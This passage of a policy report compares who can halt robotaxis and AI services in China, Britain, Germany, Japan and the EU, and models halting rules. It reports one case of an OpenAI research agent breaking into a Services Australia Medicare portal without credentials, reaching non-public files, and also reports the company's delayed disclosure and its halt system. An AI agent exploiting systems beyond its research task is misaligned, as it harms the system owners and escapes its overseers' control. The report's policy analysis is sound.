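The best evidence that permits were resuming comes from Momenta, a driving-software company, because it announced the news under its own name. Gasgoo's *Momenta Robotaxi Obtains Shenzhen Road Testing License* (2026) reported on 21 July that the company could begin road trials in Shenzhen. Three days later, The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026), a Bloomberg report, cited sources who said permits were resuming in some cities. One testing permit doesn't establish that every city was again letting companies expand their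 commercial fleets, and Shenzhen had also just loosened its own rules.

Wuhan's recovery is harder to follow. FintecDaily reported that in August a user completed a trip in the city's economic development zone, while customers in another district could place orders but got no car. Yet in November city officials said Apollo Go was conducting road tests to prepare for a phased return of its commercial pilot, according to 虎嗅网's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026). The officials may not have counted the August rides as commercial service, or the company may have cut the service back again. Either way, Wuhan still lacked full service nearly eight months after the outage.

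Baidu's fully driverless orders in Shenzhen meanwhile rose by about 170% between the second and third quarters, 虎嗅网 reported. If the fault lay in a cloud system shared by several cities, halting service only in Wuhan would have left the fault in place elsewhere, unless Baidu had repaired it. Without a published cause, outsiders cannot judge whether Wuhan's halt lasted too long or covered too little.

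### Chinese cities and the ministries above them

Chinese cities have much more control over robotaxis than Austin or San Francisco. *关于开展智能网联汽车准入和上路通行试点工作的通知*, a consultation draft from the industry and public security ministries (工业和信息化部、公安部), would set up a national pilot in which the ministries select manufacturers and models. Those vehicles could run only on designated public roads in the pilot cities. *北京市自动驾驶汽车条例（征求意见稿）*, a draft regulation from the Beijing city government (北京市人民政府), would confine automated vehicles to areas and roads that the city government chooses.

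Three departments usually share the work inside a city. Under a Shanghai draft, 上海市经济和信息化委员会's *上海市智能网联汽车测试与示范实施办法（修订稿）*, the economic commission leads, the transport commission oversees the opening of roads and the police issue number plates. Shanghai would also have a public data platform to monitor the vehicles. Xiamen's 2026 draft, 厦门市工信局's *厦门市智能网联汽车道路测试、示范应用、示范运营实施细则（2026年版）（征求意见稿）*, divides the work similarly, with the traffic police handling crashes as well as temporary plates.

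These drafts build on national testing rules from 2021, which let local authorities end a test that they consider a serious safety risk. Some cities also have their own regulations. Wuhan's took effect on 1 March 2025, according to Amara's *China's Wuhan city issues regulations to promote intelligent connected vehicle development*. As the title suggests, Wuhan's regulations are meant to promote the industry that the city also has to police.

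A robotaxi service also stopped in Zhuzhou, soon after one of its cars trapped a pedestrian underneath in December 2025. The ride-hailing company Hello had begun the trial that August. The city's public hotline said there was no date for the service's return, according to FintecDaily.

China is now writing national rules for automated vehicles. On 25 August 2026 its legislature began considering an amended road safety law that would require these vehicles to pass a test of compliance with traffic rules. The manufacturer or importer would be responsible for violations committed while the system was driving, unless it could prove that the system was not to blame. A new mandatory safety standard, which was at the final approval stage in June, deals more directly with what may have gone wrong in Wuhan. According to 凤凰网, it would require the car to work out a reasonable response with its own onboard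 system when the connection is poor or remote help fails.

### The United Kingdom's consent requirement

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives the main decision to the transport secretary, a national minister. The minister can authorise a vehicle to drive itself if it can do so safely and legally in specified places and circumstances. The minister judges safety using principles that must be designed to make these vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company, known in the Act as the authorised self-driving entity, is responsible for how the vehicle drives.

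The minister can vary, suspend or withdraw an authorisation. The company normally gets notice and a chance to respond first, but there is a quicker process for urgent cases. Since the authorisation applies throughout Great Britain, one suspension could stop every car that relies on it. The police can also stop an individual automated vehicle.

Local government has a say through a separate permit for passenger services, which exempts a service from taxi, private hire and bus laws for up to five years. If the service resembles a taxi, ministers cannot grant the permit without the consent of the taxi licensing authority in each area it would serve. In London that authority is Transport for London, and elsewhere in England it is usually the local council. This requirement is close to the veto that California's cities sought unsuccessfully in 2024.

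The veto applies when a service starts, however. Suppose Transport for London consents to a fleet, and a year later its cars begin blocking ambulances. Only ministers can suspend the permit, so Transport for London would have to persuade them to do it. It would have more influence if it had first consented only to a small area, because the company would need its consent again to expand.

Much of this is still only planned. In June 2025 the government said it would bring forward the passenger permits so that small driverless pilots could begin in spring 2026, and would implement the full Act in the second half of 2027. On that timetable, no vehicle yet has an authorisation to suspend. Permits come first and can cover vehicles still on trial, so local consent should matter before national authorisation does.

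Apollo Go, one of the companies waiting, has begun testing in the London borough of Brent with safety operators aboard and hopes to carry the public from 2027 if regulators approve, according to Telecompaper's *Baidu, Lyft start testing autonomous ride-hailing platform in London*.

### Germany's two approvals

Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2021 to allow driverless vehicles in regular service and issued an ordinance with the detailed procedures in 2022. A vehicle needs an operating permit from the Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA), and it can run only in a defined operating area that the responsible authority under state law has approved.

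Either authority can halt a service by withdrawing its approval. If the software is at fault, the KBA can withdraw the operating permit, which affects the vehicle wherever it runs. If the problem is a particular tunnel or junction, the state authority can withdraw or narrow its approval of the area. A company needs both approvals to operate, so it cannot drive an approved vehicle in a state that has not approved an area.

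The federal statute gives municipalities no general veto. Berlin and Hamburg are partial exceptions because each is both a city and a state, and can approve or refuse an operating area on its own streets. In the larger states, a mayor who wants the cars removed has to convince the state authority.

Germany's general administrative law determines how quickly an order takes effect. Officials normally hear the company first, but they can skip this step when delay would be dangerous. A legal challenge normally puts the order on hold, unless the authority declares it immediately enforceable and explains in writing why the public interest requires this. The company can then ask a court to put the order back on hold. This resembles California's practice of acting first and holding the hearing later, except that in Germany a court outside the agency can review whether the order was urgent.

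The Road Traffic Act also requires a human *technical supervisor*, who can work remotely but must be able to deactivate the vehicle. If the radio link fails, the vehicle must enter a minimal risk condition by itself. This protects people from a car nobody can control, but if every car in a fleet lost its link at once, a German city could face something like the Wuhan outage. The statute reduces this danger by requiring the car to take account of the traffic around it, but a car on a busy ring road may not have a good place to stop.

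### Japan's police power

Japan has allowed driverless services since April 2023 under an amended Road Traffic Act. The transport ministry decides whether the vehicle and its driving system meet national safety standards. The operator then needs permission from the prefecture's public safety commission, a civilian board that oversees the regional police, and must submit a plan for where and how the service will run.

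Before granting permission, the commission must hear from the mayor of each municipality on the route. One condition is that the service should improve convenience or welfare for local residents, which a mayor is well placed to judge. The mayor's opinion does not bind the commission, but unlike a Texas city, a Japanese town is guaranteed a hearing before the service begins.

The commission can suspend or revoke its permission if the operator breaks the rules. In urgent cases, the chief of a local police station can suspend the permission temporarily, for up to 30 days. None of the other three countries gives such explicit power over a whole service to an official this local. The time limit reduces the harm from a mistaken suspension because the order, unlike California's, expires unless the commission takes further action.

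Japan's experience so far comes from small services. In May 2023 the town of Eiheiji received the first permission, for slow electric carts on a short path. That October a cart touched a parked bicycle. Nobody was hurt, but the service stopped until March 2024 while engineers improved how well the carts recognised bicycles. This is weak evidence of how a commission would treat a big commercial fleet, because a town can manage without a few carts for five months more easily than a large city can manage without thousands of taxis.

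### Where each arrangement is fast and where it has a gap

| Country | Who admits the vehicle | Who approves the area | Who can stop it at once | What say the locality has |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | National ministries in the pilot programme; cities for local tests | The city government | City authorities in practice, though the legal basis in Wuhan is unclear | Extensive, but subject to the ministries |
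| United Kingdom | The transport secretary | The transport secretary, with ministers granting passenger permits | The transport secretary | Consent to a taxi-like permit at the start |
| Germany | The KBA | The state authority | The KBA for the vehicle, the state for the area | No general veto, except where the city is also a state |
| Japan | The transport ministry | The prefectural public safety commission | The local police chief, for up to 30 days | An opinion from the mayor, which is not binding |

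Japan's arrangement should be the quickest against a danger in one town, because a police chief can act without waiting for the commission. The British and German arrangements are better suited to a software fault in several cities, since one national decision can reach every affected vehicle. China's cities can act quickly because the departments that open the roads also handle licence plates and crashes. Wuhan's stop within a day is consistent with that. But it is a single case, and the stranded cars had already stopped by themselves, so it does not show that Chinese officials would be faster against a fleet that kept driving dangerously.

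Gaps appear when the official who first sees a hazard lacks the authority to deal with all of it. A Japanese police chief can stop the local service, but the same software may keep running in the next prefecture until officials there or the transport ministry act. A German state can close its own operating area but must leave the rest of the country to the KBA. In Britain, a council that consented to a service has no power of its own to suspend it. In China, the gap is in disclosure. Wuhan promised to publish its findings, but if it does not, a traffic officer in Shenzhen will have no public account of the fault to check that city's fleet against.

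## Halting an AI service offered in many countries at once

Wuhan's officials could clear Apollo Go's stalled taxis because the cars were on the city's roads. When someone in Rome uses a chatbot, the computers that produce the answers may be in Ireland or Iowa, and the company may have no office in Italy. An Italian official who wants to stop the service must either get the company to withdraw it or try to block access to it within Italy.

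### How chatbots and agents differ from cars

Several lessons from robotaxis still apply. A chatbot's users share one model, the trained software that produces its answers, so a fault can reach all of them, as it can in a robotaxi fleet. The company runs the controls and holds most of the evidence. It can also limit the service, such as by switching off image editing, much as Waymo can keep its cars off freeways.

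Most countries don't require a permit to offer an AI service, so officials have none to suspend. China is the main exception. Since August 2023, it has required companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public generative AI services that could influence opinion. Elsewhere, officials usually have to show that the service has broken some other law, such as one on data protection or online content.

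Location is also much harder to control. A company can block users whose internet address appears to be Italian, but they can use a virtual private network (VPN) to appear to be somewhere else. Other companies can build the same model into their own products, so closing one website may leave the model available under another name. Some developers let anyone download a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it responds. An order to the developer can stop new downloads from its site, but it cannot retrieve the copies people already have.

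An *agent*, an AI system that takes actions on other computers, can do harm in a country where nobody chose to use it. It can also be harder to stop safely than a chatbot, whose user loses only an answer if it stops mid-sentence. If an agent stops halfway through moving a hospital's records, some will be in the old system and some in the new.

### The orders against ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Grok

National governments have nevertheless halted chatbots, with mixed results.

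| | ChatGPT | DeepSeek | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acted | Italy | Italy | Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines |
| Date | 30 March 2023 | 30 January 2025 | From 10 January 2026 |
| Legal basis | EU data protection law | EU data protection law | National laws on online content and communications |
| What stopped | ChatGPT for users in Italy | New downloads from Italian app stores | Ordinary access through local internet providers |
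| What users could still reach | ChatGPT through a VPN, and other products built on OpenAI's models | The website, apps already on phones, and downloadable models | Grok through a VPN, and at least partly through X |
| End | 28 April 2023 | No announced end | Late January to 1 February 2026 |

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to immediately stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, seemed to have no legal ground for collecting so much of it to train models, and did not check users' ages. The order concerned data, but it effectively halted the service in Italy because a chatbot has to process a user's question to answer it. OpenAI blocked Italian users within about a day.

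On 11 April the Garante listed what OpenAI had to do, mostly by 30 April. The company added privacy notices, a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training, and an age check, and it restored the service on 28 April. California's robotaxi rules contain nothing as definite. The Garante had an easier job, though, because checking whether a website has a privacy notice is much quicker than checking whether a car will recognise the next road closure.

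During those four weeks, Italians could still use Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on an OpenAI model. A developer also launched a substitute called PizzaGPT, using the interface that OpenAI sells to other businesses. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky estimated that Italian programmers' output on GitHub, a site for sharing code, fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. They also found a rise in the use of tools for getting around blocks, which may explain part of the recovery. Such easy evasion reduces the harm from a mistaken halt, but also the protection from a justified one.

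The DeepSeek order had a weaker effect. On 28 January 2025 the Garante asked the Chinese company what data it collected. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante then ordered it to stop processing Italians' data immediately. The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, but the website kept working for many users. DeepSeek had also published the weights of its R1 model ten days before the order, so anyone with a powerful enough computer could run it without sending the company any data.

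Italy's competition authority opened a case against DeepSeek in June 2025 because the service did not warn users clearly enough that its answers could be false. It closed the case around the start of 2026, after the company promised better warnings. Italians could evidently still use the service despite the Garante's order, since the promise would otherwise have been pointless. OpenAI obeyed an Italian order because it wanted to do business in Europe, whereas DeepSeek denied doing any in Italy.

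Italy could act alone against ChatGPT in 2023 because OpenAI had no base in the EU. Since February 2024, an Irish subsidiary has provided it in the EU, which makes Ireland's data protection authority the lead regulator. Other countries' authorities can still take urgent measures, but only on their own territory and for up to three months. A company's choice of where to open an office can therefore influence which government has the most power to halt its service.

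The Grok blocks followed an outcry over people using the chatbot to make sexualised images of real women and, in some cases, children. Grok belongs to Elon Musk's company xAI and is built into his social network, X. Indonesia blocked it on 10 January 2026, Malaysia a day later and the Philippines within the week. Malaysia's regulator had already sent the companies two notices and considered their answers inadequate.

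Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation of X on 12 January, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, opened one on 26 January, but neither stopped the service. Meanwhile, xAI restricted image generation to paying users and then promised to stop Grok from putting real people in revealing clothes. Malaysia and the Philippines restored access in late January, and Indonesia did so conditionally on 1 February, after the company made written commitments.

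Malaysia blocked Grok by stopping internet providers from looking up its web address, so users could get past the block by changing a setting or using a VPN. Grok's account on X also kept replying to people. To stop those replies, the government would have had to block X, which many Malaysians used for other things. The blocks probably put pressure on xAI, but so did the investigations and the public anger, and we can't tell from the timing how much effect each had.

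### How one EU country's halt can reach the others

The EU's AI Act contains a procedure for extending one country's halt to all 27 member states. It begins with a *market surveillance authority*, the national body that enforces product rules.

Under Article 79 of the EU AI Act, a national authority with sufficient reason to think that a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must evaluate it. If the authority finds a breach of the Act, it requires the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system. If the company does not do enough in time, the authority must provisionally prohibit or restrict the system in its own country and notify the Commission and the other member states.

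If nobody objects to a national authority's measure restricting an AI system, the measure counts as justified, and the other member states must also restrict the system. If another member state objects, or the Commission thinks the measure breaks EU law, the Commission decides whether it is justified under Article 81 of the EU AI Act. If the Commission upholds the measure, every member state must restrict the system; otherwise, the country that imposed the measure must withdraw it.

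| Step | Ordinary breach | Practice that the Act prohibits |
|---|---|---|
| Company corrects the problem | At most 15 working days | At most 15 working days |
| Others may object | Three months from notification | 30 days from notification |
| Commission decides a dispute | Six months from notification | 60 days from notification |

Suppose a company in Lyon builds a customer-service chatbot on another firm's model and does not tell callers that they are talking to a machine, which breaches the Act's transparency rules. On 1 March 2027 the French authority finds the breach. The company does nothing for 15 working days, and on 23 March France bans the chatbot and notifies the other 26 countries. If nobody objects by 23 June, they must act too. If Germany objects, the Commission has until 23 September to decide. The French ban stays in force throughout, but Germans could keep using the chatbot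 for almost seven months after the French finding.

The 15 working days for the first step are a maximum, and the authority may set a shorter period. EU product law normally gives a company at least ten working days to comment before an authority takes a measure, but in an urgent case the authority can act first and hear the company afterwards. The Act sets no deadline for the evaluation that precedes these steps, so an authority could spend a year deciding whether a breach exists without missing any of the limits in the table.

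American states have no such procedure, so California's freeway order against Waymo did not oblige Arizona to restrict the cars or state an opinion. The European procedure can extend a justified halt to countries whose officials never investigated the system, but it can also extend a mistaken one, since 26 busy authorities may let three months pass without checking whether the first one was right. The company keeps its right to challenge the measures.

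Article 80 covers a likely dispute over whether a system is *high-risk*. The Act imposes extra duties on high-risk systems, including many used in hiring or education, but a company can avoid most of those duties if it concludes that its own system poses no significant risk. If an authority disagrees, it can require the company to comply, and can use the Article 79 procedure if the company refuses.

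### What the Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It did not change Articles 79 to 81, which have applied since 2 August, but it did change which breaches an authority can act on and which companies it can act against.

An authority needs a breach before it can use Article 79, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the main high-risk requirements. They will apply in December 2027 to systems for uses such as hiring, and in August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. Until then, an authority will mostly rely on the transparency rules and the list of prohibited practices. Since 2 December 2026, that list has included AI systems for making child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without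 their consent. A company that did not intend its system for this can still break the ban if such material is foreseeable and it has no adequate safeguards.

The Omnibus also moved enforcement for the best-known chatbots from national authorities to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. The Office now has exclusive power to enforce the Act against providers whose systems are built on their own general-purpose models, meaning models that can perform a wide range of tasks. It also has exclusive power over AI built into very large online platforms. Exceptions include regulated products, critical infrastructure and many systems used by the police or banks. Digital Policy Alert dates the change to 2 August 2026.

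ChatGPT and DeepSeek's own app fall under the AI Office because each company built both the model and the product. Grok does too, both for that reason and because X is a very large platform. Italy therefore could not use the AI Act to repeat either of its orders, but it could still use data protection law, which the Act leaves in place. The Lyon company would remain under the French authority because it built its chatbot on someone else's model. National authorities can therefore halt a small firm's chatbot more directly than one made by the model's developer.

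A national authority that suspects a breach by one of the large providers can ask the AI Office to assess it. The Office must take "utmost account" of the request, but it has up to four months to say whether it will act. A Texas city can expect less than this from its state, but four months is a long wait if a chatbot is producing abusive images of children.

Once the AI Office acts, it can inspect premises, demand access to a system, and order the provider to withdraw or recall it. If the provider disobeys such an order, the Office can charge it up to 5% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day it fails to comply. Before restricting a system in a country, the Office must notify that country's authority, but it does not need the authority's consent.

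### The Commission's power over models

The AI Act treats a model separately from the products built on it, so a national authority could ban one company's chatbot while dozens of other chatbots kept using the same model. The Commission can act against the model itself under Article 93 of the Act (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 93*). The Omnibus did not amend that article.

The article lets the Commission request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Under another article, a provider that ignores a request can face a fine of up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before making a request, the Commission can hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the model poses a *systemic risk*, such as serious effects on public security, and the provider offers to reduce that risk, the Commission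 can make the offer binding and close the matter.

The Commission can request that a company reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. For a withdrawal, the article requires only that the request be "necessary and appropriate". It sets no deadlines, so the Commission could act within days or talk to a company for a year. The Commission could enforce these powers only from August 2026, and no request to withdraw a model has become public.

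Withdrawing a model from the EU would also have cut off PizzaGPT and other products that relied on it. But withdrawal would not remove weights from people's computers. The Omnibus draws this distinction in explaining its ban on abusive images, suggesting that providers who keep effective control of a system, for instance through a website, could follow up cases of misuse. A provider that has published its weights often cannot know who is misusing them.

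### The breach that Australia learned of 84 days later

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, which administers Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The government did not hear about it until September.

The OpenAI agent was researching the cost of public healthcare, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026). It found a way to make the server run instructions sent through a public reporting page, without an account or password. Coker (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that the agent reached both public and non-public files. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said it also wrote files to an internal server, but OpenAI's published account did not confirm this. Neither the Australian government nor OpenAI found evidence that it had reached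 patients' records.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent got into the portal |
| Mid-August | OpenAI discovered the access while reviewing earlier activity |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed a public Services Australia inbox |
| 11 September | Staff read the email |
| 15 September | Services Australia told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cybersecurity agency |
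| 22 September | Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details |
| 24 September | The prime minister made the breach public |

These dates come mainly from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), which also reported that the agent had reached four government systems. For about the first eight of the twelve weeks before the email, OpenAI did not know what its agent had done. It then knew for roughly four weeks without telling Australia. The company said it had wanted to finish its investigation first and should have shared its early findings sooner. Albanese said it had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

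The government was also slow. After reading the email, Services Australia took 11 days to ask OpenAI for details, even though it knew that strangers might be able to run instructions on its server.

California's DMV knew within a day that a Cruise car had hit someone, though it lacked the full video, whereas Australia did not know that anything had happened. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) describes the agent as a research model. Australians were therefore not using it as a service, and a power to block chatbots would not have helped. The most useful thing the government could have done in June was to take its own portal offline and repair the flaw, which needed no authority over OpenAI. But someone had to tell the government about the flaw first. By comparison, robotaxi operators in the United States have to report their serious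 crashes within days.

### OpenAI's 35-second halt, and who could order it

OpenAI can stop its research models much faster than any government can issue an order. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a report of 18 November 2026, describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The system is called Control Room. According to OpenAI's document of the same name, *Control Room*, it is connected to every research job in which a model is producing output, and that output stops if the system fails. Stopping when control is lost is much safer for a research job than for a driverless taxi on a Wuhan ring road.

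The 35 seconds begin when someone decides to intervene. OpenAI took about two months to notice what its agent had done in Australia, so stopping it faster would have made no difference unless OpenAI had also detected the problem sooner. According to Alex Goryachev (2026), in September the company allowed staff 30 minutes to verify an automated alert and eventually aimed to make shutdown fully automatic. Control Room covers research, and OpenAI does not describe it as a way to stop ChatGPT for the public.

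No government has a clear legal power to make OpenAI halt its service worldwide. The United States comes closest in practice, because the company is based there and a federal order could reach the people who run the controls. But Congress has not authorised any agency to issue such an order. The FRONTIER Act would give the commerce secretary that power for catastrophic risks. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced on the same day in July, would require powerful AI systems to have a shutdown capability and let the homeland security secretary order its use after certain incidents. The AI Kill Switch Act was still in committee in early September, and both bills will lapse if the current Congress does not pass them.

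A California law requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents, but it does not let officials order a shutdown, and Congress could still override it. If the state found that a company was breaking some other law, it could ask a court to stop the violation.

The EU could force ChatGPT off the European market, but the AI Act mostly exempts research on models that are not yet on the market. The Commission would therefore struggle to stop a research job running in an American data centre, even if the job's AI agent was breaking into a European hospital's computers.

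OpenAI has made two promises of its own, but neither gives a foreign government the right to order a halt. Its safety policy commits it to halt further development of a model that reaches its "Critical" risk level until it has specified adequate safeguards. This commitment is voluntary in the United States, although the EU requires leading AI companies to have such a policy (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI also says it will argue for compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop.

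If Australia discovered another intrusion in progress, it could disconnect its own systems and ask OpenAI to stop the agent. If the company refused, Australia could prosecute it or block ChatGPT. A prosecution would take months, and a block would cut off Australians who had nothing to do with the intrusion, while leaving the agent running.

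## How many authorities should be able to halt a system

When more governments have the power to halt a system, an unsafe system is less likely to stay in operation, but a safe one is more likely to be halted. How much each risk changes depends on how many governments must agree to a halt.

### Three rules and the mistakes they produce

The economists Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, studied the same trade-off in organisations that choose projects. People sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones, and an organisation's structure affects how those errors combine. In a *polyarchy*, a project goes ahead if any one unit accepts it, while in a *hierarchy* every level must accept it. A polyarchy therefore accepts more projects than a hierarchy, both good and bad.

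If the "project" is a halt, any one authority can order it in a polyarchy, while all of them must agree in a hierarchy. *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) extended the analysis to committees, which can require any number of votes, such as a majority.

Suppose three authorities independently review a robotaxi fleet. If the fleet is safe, each has a chance *f* of wrongly favouring a halt. If it is dangerous, each has a chance *m* of missing the hazard. The table uses 5% for *f* and 30% for *m*. These values are illustrative and do not measure any real regulator's performance.

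| Rule | Chance of a false halt | Chance of a missed halt |
|---|---|---|
| Any one may halt | 1 − (1 − *f*)³ = 14.3% | *m*³ = 2.7% |
| A majority must agree | 3*f*²(1 − *f*) + *f*³ = 0.7% | 3*m*²(1 − *m*) + *m*³ = 21.6% |
| All must agree | *f*³ = about 0.01% | 1 − (1 − *m*)³ = 65.7% |

If any one authority can halt the fleet, the chance that a hazard goes unstopped is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, because all three must miss it. A safe fleet keeps running only when all three judge it correctly, which happens 85.7% of the time. The majority formulas add the chance that exactly two authorities make the same mistake, which can happen in three ways, to the chance that all three do.

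A single authority would have a 5% false-halt rate and miss 30% of hazards. Requiring a majority of three authorities would reduce both errors, although three reviews cost more and the decision has to wait for the second vote. Requiring unanimity would miss about two-thirds of hazards, which is hard to defend for any system that can kill people.

Whether the any-one rule or a majority is better depends on the share of alarms that are real. Suppose the authorities review 1,000 alarms and 50 involve a real hazard. The any-one rule produces about 135 false halts and one missed halt, while a majority produces about seven false halts and 11 missed ones. In that case, the any-one rule is better only if a missed halt is at least 14 times as harmful as a false one. If half the alarms are real, it is better even when a missed halt is somewhat less harmful than a false one.

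### When the authorities are not independent

Suppose one of the three authorities never votes for a halt, because it has been captured, lacks staff or believes the decision belongs to someone else. The any-one rule then misses 9% of hazards, because either of the other two can still order a halt. A majority rule misses 51%, because both of the others must spot the hazard, and a unanimity rule misses all of them.

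An authority that always favours a halt, perhaps to please a company's competitors, causes the opposite problem. Under the any-one rule, it stops every safe fleet it reviews. The rate of false halts rises to 9.8% under a majority rule but is only 0.25% under unanimity. The any-one rule therefore works well when an authority is passive but badly when one is aggressive.

The calculations also assume that each authority judges independently, using its own evidence. In the Cruise case, three agencies depended on Cruise for the video. If every authority reads the same file from the operator and draws the same conclusion, having three authorities is no better than having one, and every rule misses 30% of hazards.

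Real cases will usually fall between these extremes. Suppose every authority misses the same fifth of hazards because the operator's data doesn't show them, and each independently misses 12.5% of the rest. Each still misses 30% overall, but the rules perform differently.

| Rule | Missed, independent authorities | Missed, one authority never halts | Missed, shared data hides one hazard in five |
|---|---|---|---|
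| Any one may halt | 2.7% | 9% | 20.2% |
| A majority must agree | 21.6% | 51% | 23.4% |
| All must agree | 65.7% | 100% | 46.4% |

The any-one rule loses most of its advantage when the authorities all rely on the same data. Even a hundred authorities would miss the 20% of hazards that don't appear in that data. A school district with cameras on its buses may add more protection than another state agency that receives the company's report, even if the district can only pass its evidence to someone with the power to act.

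Having several authorities can also make each of them less alert. An official who expects another agency to act may prefer to let that agency take the blame for a mistake. If this raised each authority's chance of missing a hazard from 30% to 60%, three authorities working independently would miss 21.6% of hazards under a rule that lets any one of them halt the system. They would miss the same share under a majority rule if each one's chance of missing a hazard stayed at 30%.

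### What a halt costs in injuries

The number of injuries a false halt would cause depends on how much more often human drivers crash than robotaxis do. The best independent evidence comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that American car insurers fund.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. Companies had to report tiny bumps that most drivers would ignore, so the researchers read each report and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person might have reported to the police. They counted 64 Waymo crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%).

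The difference was 76% in Phoenix but 35% in San Francisco. Waymo's rate in Austin was slightly higher than the human rate, but that rate was based on two crashes. Overall, Waymo had 0.28 injury crashes per million miles and human drivers had 1.49. Part of that gap arises because about half the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes had nobody inside to injure.

Waymo's own comparison covers 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. The company reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for its cars, 82% lower than the 3.77 for human drivers. It reports a 95% lower rate of crashes that cause serious injury or death.

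Both comparisons find that Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers, but they differ on how often humans crash. In San Francisco, Waymo's figure for humans is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the figure from Teoh and colleagues at the IIHS is 1.27. Waymo adds an estimate of unreported crashes and gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most. Teoh and colleagues count only crashes in police records, and their figure covers a wider urban area. Waymo's adjustments are reasonable, but they also make its cars look safer by comparison.

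Insurance claims provide a check that does not depend on police reports. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re studied 25.3 million miles and found 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers, though their study was not independent of Waymo either.

None of this shows that other companies' robotaxis are safe. Those companies do not publish their mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers every company that reports crashes, but can compare only the kinds of crash, not the rates.

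A fleet with a good average crash rate can also have a specific fault. It can crash 68% less than human drivers and still drive into closed lanes whenever it meets a certain layout of cones. Both comparisons leave out freeways, so California cannot use them to estimate how many injuries its freeway order against Waymo might cause or prevent.

### When a narrow halt beats a full one

A regulator should halt a system when

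*p* × *H* > *C*

where *p* is the probability that the fault is real, *H* is the harm it would cause each day if the system kept running, and *C* is the daily cost of the halt. That cost includes extra crashes by human drivers, as well as lost fares and longer waits.

Earlier in 2026, Waymo's fleet was driving more than 4 million miles a week, and the company estimated that it prevented about one serious-injury crash every eight days. If human drivers covered all those miles instead, they would have about 1.8 more injury crashes a day than the fleet by Waymo's rates, or 0.7 more by Teoh and colleagues' rates.

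Suppose that stopping the whole fleet would cause one extra injury crash a day and that keeping it off freeways would cause 0.1. Suppose also that officials think there is a 50% chance that the software has a serious fault. Such a fault would cause one injury crash a day, and 90% of those crashes would happen on freeways.

| Decision | Expected crashes from the fault, per day | Extra crashes by human drivers, per day | Total per day |
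|---|---|---|---|
| No halt | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Freeways only | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Full halt | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The freeway halt is the best choice because it removes most of the danger at a tenth of the cost. It is worth ordering whenever the probability of a fault exceeds 11% (0.1 divided by 0.9). The full halt is worse than doing nothing, even though the fault may well be real.

The answer changes if the fault is more dangerous or can appear anywhere. Suppose it would cause six injury crashes a day, half of them on ordinary streets. At the same 50% probability, we would expect three crashes a day from doing nothing, 1.6 from the freeway halt and one from the full halt, so the full halt would be best. The Cruise fault resembled this one in that a car could drag a pedestrian on any street.

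Counting all injury crashes equally is a simplification. A car that drives into a road crew could kill several people, and that is a reason to give such a crash more weight than a minor collision between two cars.

### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

Airliners offer a test of the any-one rule, because each country can close its airspace to an aircraft model without other countries' consent. On 10 March 2019, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. Another had crashed in Indonesia less than five months earlier, killing 189. Investigators later linked both crashes to flight-control software used across the whole fleet.

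China grounded the aircraft the day after the Ethiopian crash, and Indonesia followed within hours. That same day the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator that had approved the design, wrote to its foreign counterparts to say it would act if the data indicated a need (FAA, 2019). The European Union and Britain grounded the aircraft on 12 March without waiting for the FAA.

Canada grounded the Boeing 737 Max on 13 March, and the United States followed hours later. By then some 40 other countries had acted, according to WHYY's *U.S., Canada ground Boeing 737 Max 8s after Ethiopia crash*. In its emergency order, the FAA (2019) cited new evidence from the wreckage and refined satellite data that suggested similarities between the crashes. The FAA was among the last major regulators to act, though Japan's waited another day.

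| Authority | Grounded the aircraft | Let it return |
|---|---|---|
| China | 11 March 2019 | Passenger flights resumed in January 2023 |
| European Union | 12 March 2019 | 27 January 2021 |
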